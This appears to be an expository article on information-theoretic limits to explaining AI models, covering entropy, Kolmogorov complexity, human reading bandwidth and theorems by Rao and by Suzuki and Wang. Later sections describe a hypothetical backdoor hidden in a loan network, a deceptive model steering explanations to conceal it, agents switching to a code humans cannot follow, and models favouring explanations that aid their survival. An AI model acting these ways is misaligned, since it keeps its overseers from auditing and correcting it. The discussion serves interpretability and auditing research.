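# Information-Theoretic Limits on Explaining AI Models to People

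## Models, explanations and bits

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures descriptions in bits. Researchers who study explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) models use it to ask how short an explanation can be, and how much of a model's behaviour a short one must leave out. The mathematics comes from two theories. Claude Shannon published the first in 1948, and Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each independently developed the second in the 1960s.

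An AI model is a function that takes an input, such as a question or a loan application, and returns an output. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these gradually until the model gives the outputs its developers want on a large set of examples, and after that the parameters stay fixed. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. At 16 bits each, those take up 5.6 terabytes.

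Someone who downloads such a file has the whole model, and its outputs follow from the file by arithmetic, but this is not enough to understand it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a researcher with the learning algorithm, settings, data and code has a complete representation of how the weights change during training, yet can still lack "pragmatic understanding". This is the ability to see the representation's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and to intervene successfully. A similar gap remains once the model is trained. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce certain outputs for a given input.

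### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a model is anything a person receives in order to understand or predict what the model does: a text, a rule, a list of features, a diagram or a simpler model. An invented example illustrates most of these. A bank decides on loans with a small neural network of 5,000 parameters, whose inputs are an applicant's annual income, debts and years in the current job. The network rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of annual income and approves everyone else. The bank's staff have only the model file, so they don't know this simple rule. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $18,000, or 45% of income, is rejected and asks why.

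The bank could reply with feature scores, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI and causality, names the two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the input in question, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs. The applicant might see −9 for debts, +5 for income and 0 for years in the job.

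The Anchors method looks for a condition that covers the applicant and within which the decision stays the same. This gives a rule such as "reject if income is under $45,000 and debts are at least $18,000", which implies nothing about applicants who don't meet the condition. A counterfactual explanation describes how to adjust an input to get a different, usually more favourable, prediction (*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, 2026). Here, the applicant would have been approved with $2,000 less debt. The bank could also train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network. The surrogate might be a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions, which the bank could hand out as the explanation.

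Diagrams of internal mechanisms come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and for the circuits that combine them. They draw the result as a graph. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites a circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It lets the model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

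Language models can also explain their own answers in plain text. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and adds that all birds can fly.

Local explanations, such as the counterfactual, concern one input or a small region around it. The 40% rule would be a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour on all inputs. Taxonomies such as the one in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also sort methods by timing. A post-hoc method explains a trained model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that a person can inspect directly, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree.

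### Faithfulness, comprehensibility and simulatability

People may mean different things when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation and its implications match what the model does. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand and use the explanation. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Suppose the bank tries three explanations of its network in turn.

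Suppose a bank explains its loan network by saying, "The network rejects people who earn less than $30,000." Of the bank's last 100 applicants, 50 earned less than that, and the network rejected 45 of them because low earners in this town tend to carry heavy debts. It rejected 5 of the other 50. A reader who trusts the explanation therefore predicts 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. The explanation is still unfaithful, since the network approves a low earner with no debts. Only some tests of simulatability expose this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports a distinction by Hase and Bansal between forward simulation, where people predict the output from an input and an explanation, and counterfactual simulation, where they see the original input, output and explanation and then predict the output for an altered input. The $30,000 explanation scores 90% on forward simulation.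 In counterfactual simulation, a reader asked about a rejected low earner who has since paid off every debt would wrongly predict another rejection.

Next the bank prints out all 5,000 parameters with instructions for the arithmetic. The printout is perfectly faithful, so a clerk with a calculator, at ten seconds per multiplication, could correctly work out the decision on any applicant in about fourteen hours. But nobody can take in the list, and the clerk would still have little idea what the model will decide for the next applicant. Chen and colleagues use raw weights as their example of a perfectly faithful explanation that is hardly simulatable. They are right for any sizeable model, because a reader who cannot take in an explanation cannot predict much from it.

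The third attempt is "The network weighs your debts against your income." This is true and anyone can follow it, but it gives no threshold, so a reader cannot tell what will happen to an applicant whose debts are 35% of income. The 40% rule would have done well on all three counts.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures faithfulness by treating an explanation as a second, simpler function and calculating the error between it and the model, either on average over the inputs that occur in practice or at the single worst input. The $30,000 explanation has an average error of 10% on the bank's applicants. Its worst-case error is the maximum possible, because for some applicants it gives the opposite decision to the model's.

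Plausibility, or how good an explanation seems to people, is different from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it gave readers a wrong picture of the model. Checking faithfulness directly is difficult because, as *ALMANACS* (2023) notes, nobody has a transparent record of the model's real reasoning to compare an explanation with.

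What a reader learns from an explanation also depends on background knowledge, which is what they already know about the model or the world. In another example from the same paper by Chen and colleagues, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", but only for a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores. If the model's information about pigs is different, it can answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. "Omnivore" is a concept, meaning a category or property that a person or a model uses to group cases, like "red" or, in chess, "fork".

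### Shannon's measures

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It is also the unit of storage, a single 0 or 1. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code, so it depends on the code. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each day: sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth. A code that gives each report two bits uses two bits a day. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses one bit for sun, two for cloud and three for rain or snow, and averages 1.75 bits a day.

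Entropy is the average information in one outcome of a random source. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The weather station has 1.75 bits, so no code for it can have a shorter average length than the second one above. Shannon proved that the shortest achievable average code length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) covers this result and the other measures in this section.

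Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bank's network rejected 50 applicants out of 100, so the decision on a random applicant has 1 bit of uncertainty. Once a reader knows whether the applicant's income is above or below $30,000, one decision is nine times as likely as the other, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between income group and decision is therefore 0.53 bits. Rao describes a proposal by Jung and Nardelli to measure explainability as the mutual information between explanation and prediction, given the user's background knowledge. On that measure, a clerk who already knows the 40% rule and the applicant's figures gains zero bits from any explanation of the decision.

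The rate–distortion function, R(D), covers descriptions that may contain mistakes. It is the fewest bits per symbol that describe a random source with average error no greater than D. Shannon proved that it equals a minimum of mutual information:

R(D) = min I(X; Z), over all descriptions Z of the source X with average error at most D.

In a description of a long run of fair coin tosses, the error is the share of tosses that the description gets wrong. An exact record takes 1 bit per toss. If one toss in ten may be wrong, the description needs only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss. If half may be wrong, it needs none, because the reader can guess heads every time. The figure of 0.53 matches the one for the bank because the income group is itself a description of the network's decisions that is wrong one time in ten. The reduction is possible only over long runs, since no code can send half a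 bit about a single toss. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey work that applies the same function to decision-makers, human or artificial, who can process only a limited number of bits.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov's theory does not need a random source. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, but the Python program `print("01"*1000000)` produces it with 19 characters, or 152 bits at 8 bits per character. The first billion digits of π also have a short program. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly does not. Grünwald and Vitányi show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) that fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k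 bits shorter than the string itself, so the chance that a program could shorten the coin-toss record by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, so the measure is informative for large objects but nearly meaningless for tiny ones. No program can compute the complexity of every string. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit, but in general nobody can tell how far below it the true value lies.

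The definition extends from strings to functions, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that returns the model's output for every input. For the bank's network, this is much smaller than the file, because the 5,000 parameters take 80,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the test `debts>0.4*income` has 16 characters, or 128 bits. The size of a model's file, plus the size of a short program to run it, is only an upper limit on the model's complexity.

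### Random sources and fixed objects

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly, because entropy is a property of a source and complexity is a property of a single string. Two million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of two million bits, even in the very unlikely case that they produce "01" a million times over. The complexity of that string is about 150 bits. Conversely, Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that sends only one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a file of enormous Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov found the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel.

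The theories agree on average when the probability distribution is simple. For any source whose probabilities a program can compute, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. That excess is tiny for a fair coin but huge for a distribution that puts all its probability on one complicated string, because the entropy is zero and all the complexity comes from describing the distribution.

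A trained model, like the novel, has no entropy of its own until someone names a source, because its parameters are fixed. The source could be the stream of applicants, as in the 0.53-bit calculation, or the range of models that training might have produced from different random starting weights. A limit in Shannon's terms then holds on average over that source, and a particular model may need many more or many fewer bits. A limit in Kolmogorov's terms holds for the one model at hand, but it includes an unspecified constant and a quantity that can't be computed in general.

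The same distinction between sources and individual objects applies to descriptions that allow errors. Shannon's theory gives one rate–distortion curve per source, whereas *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* proves that individual objects have their own curves, which take many different shapes, many of them nothing like Shannon's.

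## The argument from limited human bandwidth

Nobody can read several terabytes, and some researchers conclude from this that nobody can fully understand a large AI model. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large model contains very many bits that affect its behaviour.
2. A full explanation of the model must convey all of those bits.
3. A person can take in only a small number of bits.
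4. Therefore no person can take in a full explanation of the model.

The first premise includes the words "that affect its behaviour" because some bits in a file may make no difference. The bank's loan network, for example, takes up 80,000 bits, but a rule of 128 bits gives the same decisions. The conclusion leaves open whether a person could manage with less than a full explanation, and whether a group could understand what no single member understands.

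### Who makes the argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil an advanced model's behaviour into an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if someone could compress the behaviour that far, it would suggest that a far simpler and more efficient model could have done the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

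Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a short explanation could cover a model's main features, but object that it would lose the edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. "The car brakes for pedestrians" may be true of a driving system on almost every trip, but it doesn't show whether the car would brake for one in a dinosaur costume. Much of a model's complexity deals with such inputs, and the risks often come from them.

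The article also lists disappointing results from interpretability research. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components whose performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly. This is only weak evidence for a limit on human bandwidth, because a poor method would fail even if a short explanation existed. Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't want researchers to stop trying to understand models. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual parts, and point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule.

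Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds that the problem gets worse as models grow. User studies have found that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. If that limit stays fixed, explanations of larger models have to leave out more. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters is 200 million times the size of a one-kilobyte explanation, and a model with a trillion is two billion times the size. Pictures can raise the limit somewhat, but the ratio of model size to explanation size still grows with the model.

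These ratios compare the size of the explanation with the size of the file, though, and a bigger file doesn't always mean more complicated behaviour. If the bank retrained its loan network with five million parameters and it made the same decisions, the 40% rule would still explain them completely. Sarkar's point applies to the extent that developers use the extra parameters to make models do more, which is usually why they add them.

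In April 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to a research agenda by Lee Sharkey, who wanted descriptions of neural networks that are both short and accurate. Greenblatt wrote that a full explanation probably can't be much smaller than the network, so a 10-terabyte model might need a "model manual" of about 10 terabytes, or roughly ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 books. Greenblatt also suggested producing parts of the manual only on request, or accepting an explanation that was far from complete.

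Sharkey replied that the estimate seemed reasonable, and asked whether AI systems could do most of the analysis. How much of a network people need to understand would also depend on the purpose. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of it, while other uses might require explaining well over 99.99%. Greenblatt agreed that the plan was plausible, but wanted researchers to acknowledge that a "short" description of this kind would still be enormous.

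On Greenblatt's scale, 0.0001% of the manual is as long as ten novels. A person could read that much in about a month, but it would be hard to find the right 0.0001%.

### How much a person can take in

A model with a trillion parameters, a little over a third as many as Kimi-K3.1-Pro, takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Someone who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would read for 80,000 hours. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute as the usual reading speed for non-fiction. At that speed, the person would read 1.14 billion words. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that is 5.7 billion bits, or 0.71 gigabytes. Reading 2 terabytes at this rate would take 2,800 working lives.

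A computer normally stores each character of English text in eight bits, but Shannon estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. The paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind takes up a kilobyte on disk, but by this estimate it carries only about 125 bytes of information. Someone writing a manual could try to pack more into each character by making the text less predictable, but this would probably slow the reader down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, note that expert typists slow down drastically when they copy random characters.

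Few people read for eight hours a day. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) puts a reasonable lifetime total at 7,280 books, or two a week for 70 years. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000. Reading Greenblatt's ten million books at two a week would take about 1,400 lifetimes, and reading the shortened version of 100,000 books would take about fourteen.

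Zheng and Meister estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at 10 bits per second, whereas the senses gather about a billion. They argue that almost everything people do deliberately is about this slow. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A typist who copies 120 words a minute produces ten characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded had looked at it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards at 17.7 bits per second.

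Other estimates vary. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at 13 bits per second, while an earlier study of 17 languages found 39 for speech. The lower figure takes context into account. A listener who has followed the conversation can often guess the next word, and so learns less from hearing it.

| Estimate | Bits per second | Total in 80,000 hours | Working lives for 2 TB |
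| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human behaviour in general (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 0.36 GB | 5,600 |
| Conversational English (*From "um" to "yeah"*) | 13 | 0.47 GB | 4,300 |
| Reading at 238 words a minute (Xie and Alanwar) | 20 | 0.71 GB | 2,800 |
| Speech in 17 languages (Zheng and Meister) | 39 | 1.4 GB | 1,400 |
| Reading, highest estimate (Zheng and Meister) | 45 | 1.6 GB | 1,200 |

According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. This objection hardly affects the bandwidth argument, because reading an explanation is a conscious task. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

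People who use a model every day might still absorb a feel for it without noticing. Zheng and Meister consider a similar suggestion about vision and doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, who saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. By their calculation, a kitten whose brain adapted perfectly would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They concede that unconscious learning could in principle exceed the limit, but know of no convincing account of how.

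*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the existing estimates come from people who used their natural bodies and a fixed interface, such as a keyboard, so a different interface might allow a different rate. But even someone who took in information a hundred times as fast as an ordinary reader would need 28 working lives to take in 2 terabytes.

Most readers have far less time than this, and they forget much of what they read. A rejected loan applicant might spend five minutes on an explanation, enough time to read about 1,200 words, or 6,000 bits. The world record for memorising random binary digits in five minutes is 1,467.

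A team of 2,800 people could divide the 2 terabytes between them and finish in 40 years. Nobody on the team would understand the whole model, but hospitals work even though no doctor knows all of medicine. This works only if the subject can be divided into parts that specialists can understand separately. If a model's answer to one question depended on all 2,800 parts, the team would have to work it out by talking to each other, at 13 to 39 bits per second.

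### How many bits the weights hold

The size of a model's file overstates how much the model contains. Researchers have several ways to estimate by how much.

One way to shrink a model is quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounded the weights of language models with up to 175 billion parameters to three or four bits each and found little loss of accuracy. At four bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes.

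Another way is pruning, which means removing weights. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed at least half the weights of similarly large models, again with little loss. Removing half the weights saves less than half the bits, because the description has to record which weights are left. If the remaining weights follow no particular pattern, this record takes one bit per original weight, so the average falls from 16 bits to 9.

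Researchers have also measured how much a model can memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and counted the bits needed to specify the facts the models learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of bits, which a model can only memorise because they contain no patterns. They found that models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 barely raised this capacity.

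At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 450 gigabytes, which would take 630 working lives to read. At 2 bits, they hold 250 gigabytes, or 350 working lives. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest models Morris and colleagues used had about 1.5 billion parameters. Both experiments also measured how much models can memorise, not their Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody knows for any large model.

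The argument still holds after these corrections, because 250 gigabytes, like 2 terabytes, is more than a person can read. But the corrections also show that many of the bits may be ordinary facts. A model that has memorised the capital of every country uses some of its capacity to store them. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves can be told that it answers questions about capitals correctly, and can look up the capitals in an atlas.

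Deciding how many of the remaining bits matter is harder. Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disagreed about this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from 2023. Greenblatt proposed judging an explanation by how well a model would perform if researchers replaced its parts with the explanation's description of them. A model that predicts words only from how common they are would score 0%, and GPT-4 would score 100%. Greenblatt roughly estimated that if the altered model scored under 98%, it would perform no better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. The explanation might therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable, including whatever makes it more dangerous.

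Nanda found this point compelling but thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between the models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. If so, researchers could study those places and ignore most of the rest. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could explain those places so precisely without also understanding the rest.

### Complete descriptions that explain nothing

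A model's training code, training data and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) describe it as completely as its weights do. Anyone who has all three can rerun the training and get the same weights, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order.

In the case of a language model, this description is no easier for people to read than the weights. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 245 billion words. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading 350 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish them.

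Some models need no such data. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random weights and the rules of the game. The rules, the training program and the random seed would probably fit in a megabyte, about the size of a novel, and they determine all of the network's millions of weights. A programmer could read that megabyte in a few weeks and still not know why AlphaZero sacrifices a bishop in a particular position.

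AlphaZero's program is short enough for a person to take in, which is a serious problem for the bandwidth argument. If a "full explanation" means a complete description, the program is one, and the argument's conclusion is false. If it means something that gives the reader understanding, the number of bits in the model doesn't determine how long it has to be. Nobody could use the program to predict a move without doing an enormous amount of arithmetic.

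The same is true of weights, even for someone with unlimited memory and reading speed. Suppose the clerk who needed fourteen hours for one loan decision had memorised a trillion-parameter model that uses each parameter once for every word it produces. Working day and night at the same speed, the clerk would still need more than 300,000 years to work out the first word of an answer.

Defenders of the argument can repair it by counting only explanations that a person can use in a reasonable time. They would then have to show that every usable explanation is long, which they can't do from file sizes. The existing theorems concern explanations of a specified form, such as a list of inputs or a simpler model.

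Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark about simpler models needs a similar qualification. They argue that if a paragraph could explain a model, engineers could probably have built something far more efficient. This holds if the paragraph gives a quick procedure for finding the output. "It plays the move that leads to a forced win, if there is one" is a short, precise description of a perfect chess player, but it doesn't help anyone build one, because searching through all possible games would take far too long.

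### Explanation on request

People rarely want a full explanation. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who is late and explains that the bus was cancelled. The employer doesn't need an account of the employee's brain, or even of the rest of the morning. The explanation works because both people know the question is why the employee didn't arrive at the usual time.

The same approach would work for models if someone could produce the relevant part of the manual whenever a person asked for it. Some evidence suggests that short answers drawn from a full record work better than a fixed summary. Research papers leave out failed attempts and many details for the sake of human readers. Xie and Alanwar report an experiment in which replacing papers with packages that kept the raw evidence and the project's history raised accuracy on questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%.

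Interpretability researchers already work on narrow questions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, then isolated the part of each model responsible for a single simple task. These parts often have only a few connections, which are easy to interpret. However, forcing more weights to be zero makes a model less capable.

People can also learn a lot from a few bits if they choose their questions well. Zheng and Meister illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions, where each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million. If the bank's staff had a list of a million rules that their loan network might be following, they could identify the right one with twenty questions, provided that it was on the list and all twenty answers were true.

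Suppose a dishonest programmer has secretly trained the network to approve anyone whose income ends in the digits 4417, whatever their debts. An applicant who asks why they were rejected will be given the correct reason, the 40% rule. A tester who tries random applicants with heavy debts will need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of finding the trick, because only one income in 10,000 ends in those digits. Someone could find it with one question, "Do the last digits of the income ever matter?", but most people would have no reason to ask it.

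One response is to let the model help with the questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should explain itself in conversation, much as a teacher would. It would estimate what the user knows and choose what to explain next accordingly. This could save a great deal of bandwidth by not repeating what the user already understood, and the model could raise topics the user hadn't thought of.

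The approach gives up some completeness, however, and Kim and colleagues consider it less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive. A deceptive model could hide the 4417 rule by talking about something else. The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation, so two people may get quite different ones.

### AI systems as readers

Sharkey suggested having AI systems do most of the work. An AI auditor could read all 2 terabytes of another model's weights and give people a page on what they needed to know. Human bandwidth would then be a problem only at the last step, when people read the page. AI systems also don't have to use human language with each other. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents discovered that they were both AIs and switched from English to a modem-like sound code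 that no human could follow.

People would still get only a page. The auditor would have to decide which of the model's many exceptions to mention, and readers couldn't check that decision without reading everything it left out. They would also have to trust the auditor, which is probably a large model that nobody fully understands either. Sarkar warns that a sufficiently complex model could come to favour explanations that help it survive or keep its users engaged. An auditor might do the same, and if it were a copy of the model it was auditing, it might have the same faults.

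People can test an auditor on models whose faults they already know, for example by planting the 4417 rule and seeing whether the auditor reports it. Greenblatt argues in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that if testers can plant a fault only by simple means, it may be much easier to find than one that arises naturally. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that an auditor is good enough. If testers can use any means, they can design the fault to defeat the particular method under test, so an auditor that fails might still be useful for catching natural faults.

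### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Sometimes a person doesn't have to trust whoever did the reading. For certain claims, checking takes much less work than finding the answer.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, is a simple example of a computation that is easier to check than to carry out. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers by the method taught in school takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the result. The checker tests whether A × B = C by picking a random column r of zeros and ones, then comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. The two always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Each test takes about 300 million multiplications, and after twenty tests the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

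*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) extended this idea to a much wider range of calculations. A powerful computer does the work and then answers a series of random questions from a weak one. If the result is wrong, the powerful computer is very unlikely to pass this check, whatever strategy it uses. The PCP theorem, a related result from the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker who looks at a small, fixed number of randomly chosen places will probably notice if the proof is wrong, no matter how long it is.

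A person who relies on a program to check a claim needs to receive only one bit, indicating whether the claim passed. The person has to trust the program, but it can be short enough to read. This largely solves the trust problem for claims that someone can state precisely and prove.

Many claims about models don't meet those conditions. Checking that a model gave a certain output for a certain input is fairly easy, but it doesn't show why the model did so or what it will do with the next input. A claim about every possible input, such as "the network rejects everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income", needs a proof that covers all of them, and for a large model there may be no proof of manageable length. The bank can at least state that claim precisely. To prove that the network treats applicants fairly, someone would first have to define fairness in terms of incomes, debts and decisions.

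## How short an exact explanation can be

Several theorems compare the length of an explanation with the length of the model's shortest possible description, rather than with the size of the model's file. They concern exact explanations, which reproduce the model's behaviour without error.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao, who treats an explanation as a second function, measures its length by its Kolmogorov complexity. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly shorter than the model's shortest program gives a different output from the model on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction:

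1. Suppose an explanation agrees with the model on every input, and its shortest program is shorter than the model's.
2. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so the explanation's program also computes the model.
3. The model then has a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

The shortest exact explanation is therefore as long as the model's shortest program. The word "significantly" allows the lengths to differ by a constant number of bits, but this allowance is unnecessary in the proof if both programs are in the same language.

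The theorem assumes almost nothing, so it holds for a neural network, a tax table or a pocket calculator, however it was built. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about any particular model. For example, it allows the 128-bit rule as an exact explanation of the bank's loan network. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a large language model, so we can't tell which explanations of such a model the theorem rules out.

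The theorem also doesn't show how often a shorter explanation is wrong. For example, the dishonest programmer's version of the loan network approves anyone whose income ends in 4417. Its test for rejection is `debts>0.4*income and income%10000!=4417`, which has 39 characters, or 312 bits. If no shorter program does the same job, the theorem guarantees that the 128-bit rule is wrong about at least one applicant. The rule is wrong about one heavily indebted applicant in 10,000, but the theorem would apply equally if it were wrong about half of them.

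Rao also claims that a shorter explanation must have some average error over the inputs that occur in practice. This is true only if every possible input can occur. If no applicant ever has an income ending in 4417, the 40% rule has an average error of zero, even though it is shorter than the model's program. Rao's proof relies on describing the model as a simpler one plus corrections for the inputs that never occur, but those corrections may take many bits. An explanation can therefore match the model on every input anyone has seen and still omit a hidden rule that applies to other inputs.

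### Rao's conclusion for regulators

Rao argues from these results that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. People can understand explanations only up to a certain length, and the shortest program for a model with unrestricted capabilities may be longer than that. In that case, any explanation they can understand will contain errors, which Rao argues become non-negligible as the gap in length grows. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, decide how much error to accept, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

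The gap theorem proves that errors exist, but not that they grow with the length of the model. Rao's lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, whatever the model's length. If a model gives credit scores in whole points, the limit is one point, whether its shortest program is slightly too long for people or a terabyte too long. The limit also applies only to the worst input, so an explanation that was wrong by one point for only one applicant in a billion would satisfy it.

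Rao's argument also equates capability with complexity. A short program can play perfect chess if given enough time, so a limit on complexity isn't necessarily a limit on capability.

A law that required "full explainability" of every model, with no allowance for error, would probably be impossible to satisfy, but few laws are that strict. Rao's main example, Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, requires enough transparency to let users "interpret the system's output". Rao sees a possible conflict between this requirement and the accuracy that high-risk systems need. But users can interpret an output without an exact account of the whole model, so the theorem doesn't show that Article 13 is impossible to satisfy.

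### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao has to assume that the model is complex. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the complexity of the task instead. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The model performs it well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the model.

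Tasks such as conversation and image generation are inherently complex, and developers won't give up good performance. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations usually can't be completely faithful, and that AI governance should assume they are always incomplete.

The proof needs a precise version of each condition. A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. The log-perplexity of y is log₂(1/Q(y|x)), which is zero if the model is certain to give y and rises by one bit each time the probability halves. A good model has low log-perplexity on correct answers.

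An explanation of the model's behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. This excludes serial numbers, which could identify each model without revealing what it does. Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a proxy for comprehensibility, reasoning that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read. They measure the task's complexity by the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct answer y given x.

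For an explanation e with |e| characters, each taking at most L bits, they prove that

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the answer. If the correct answer is complex and the model is likely to give it, the explanation has to be long. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs.

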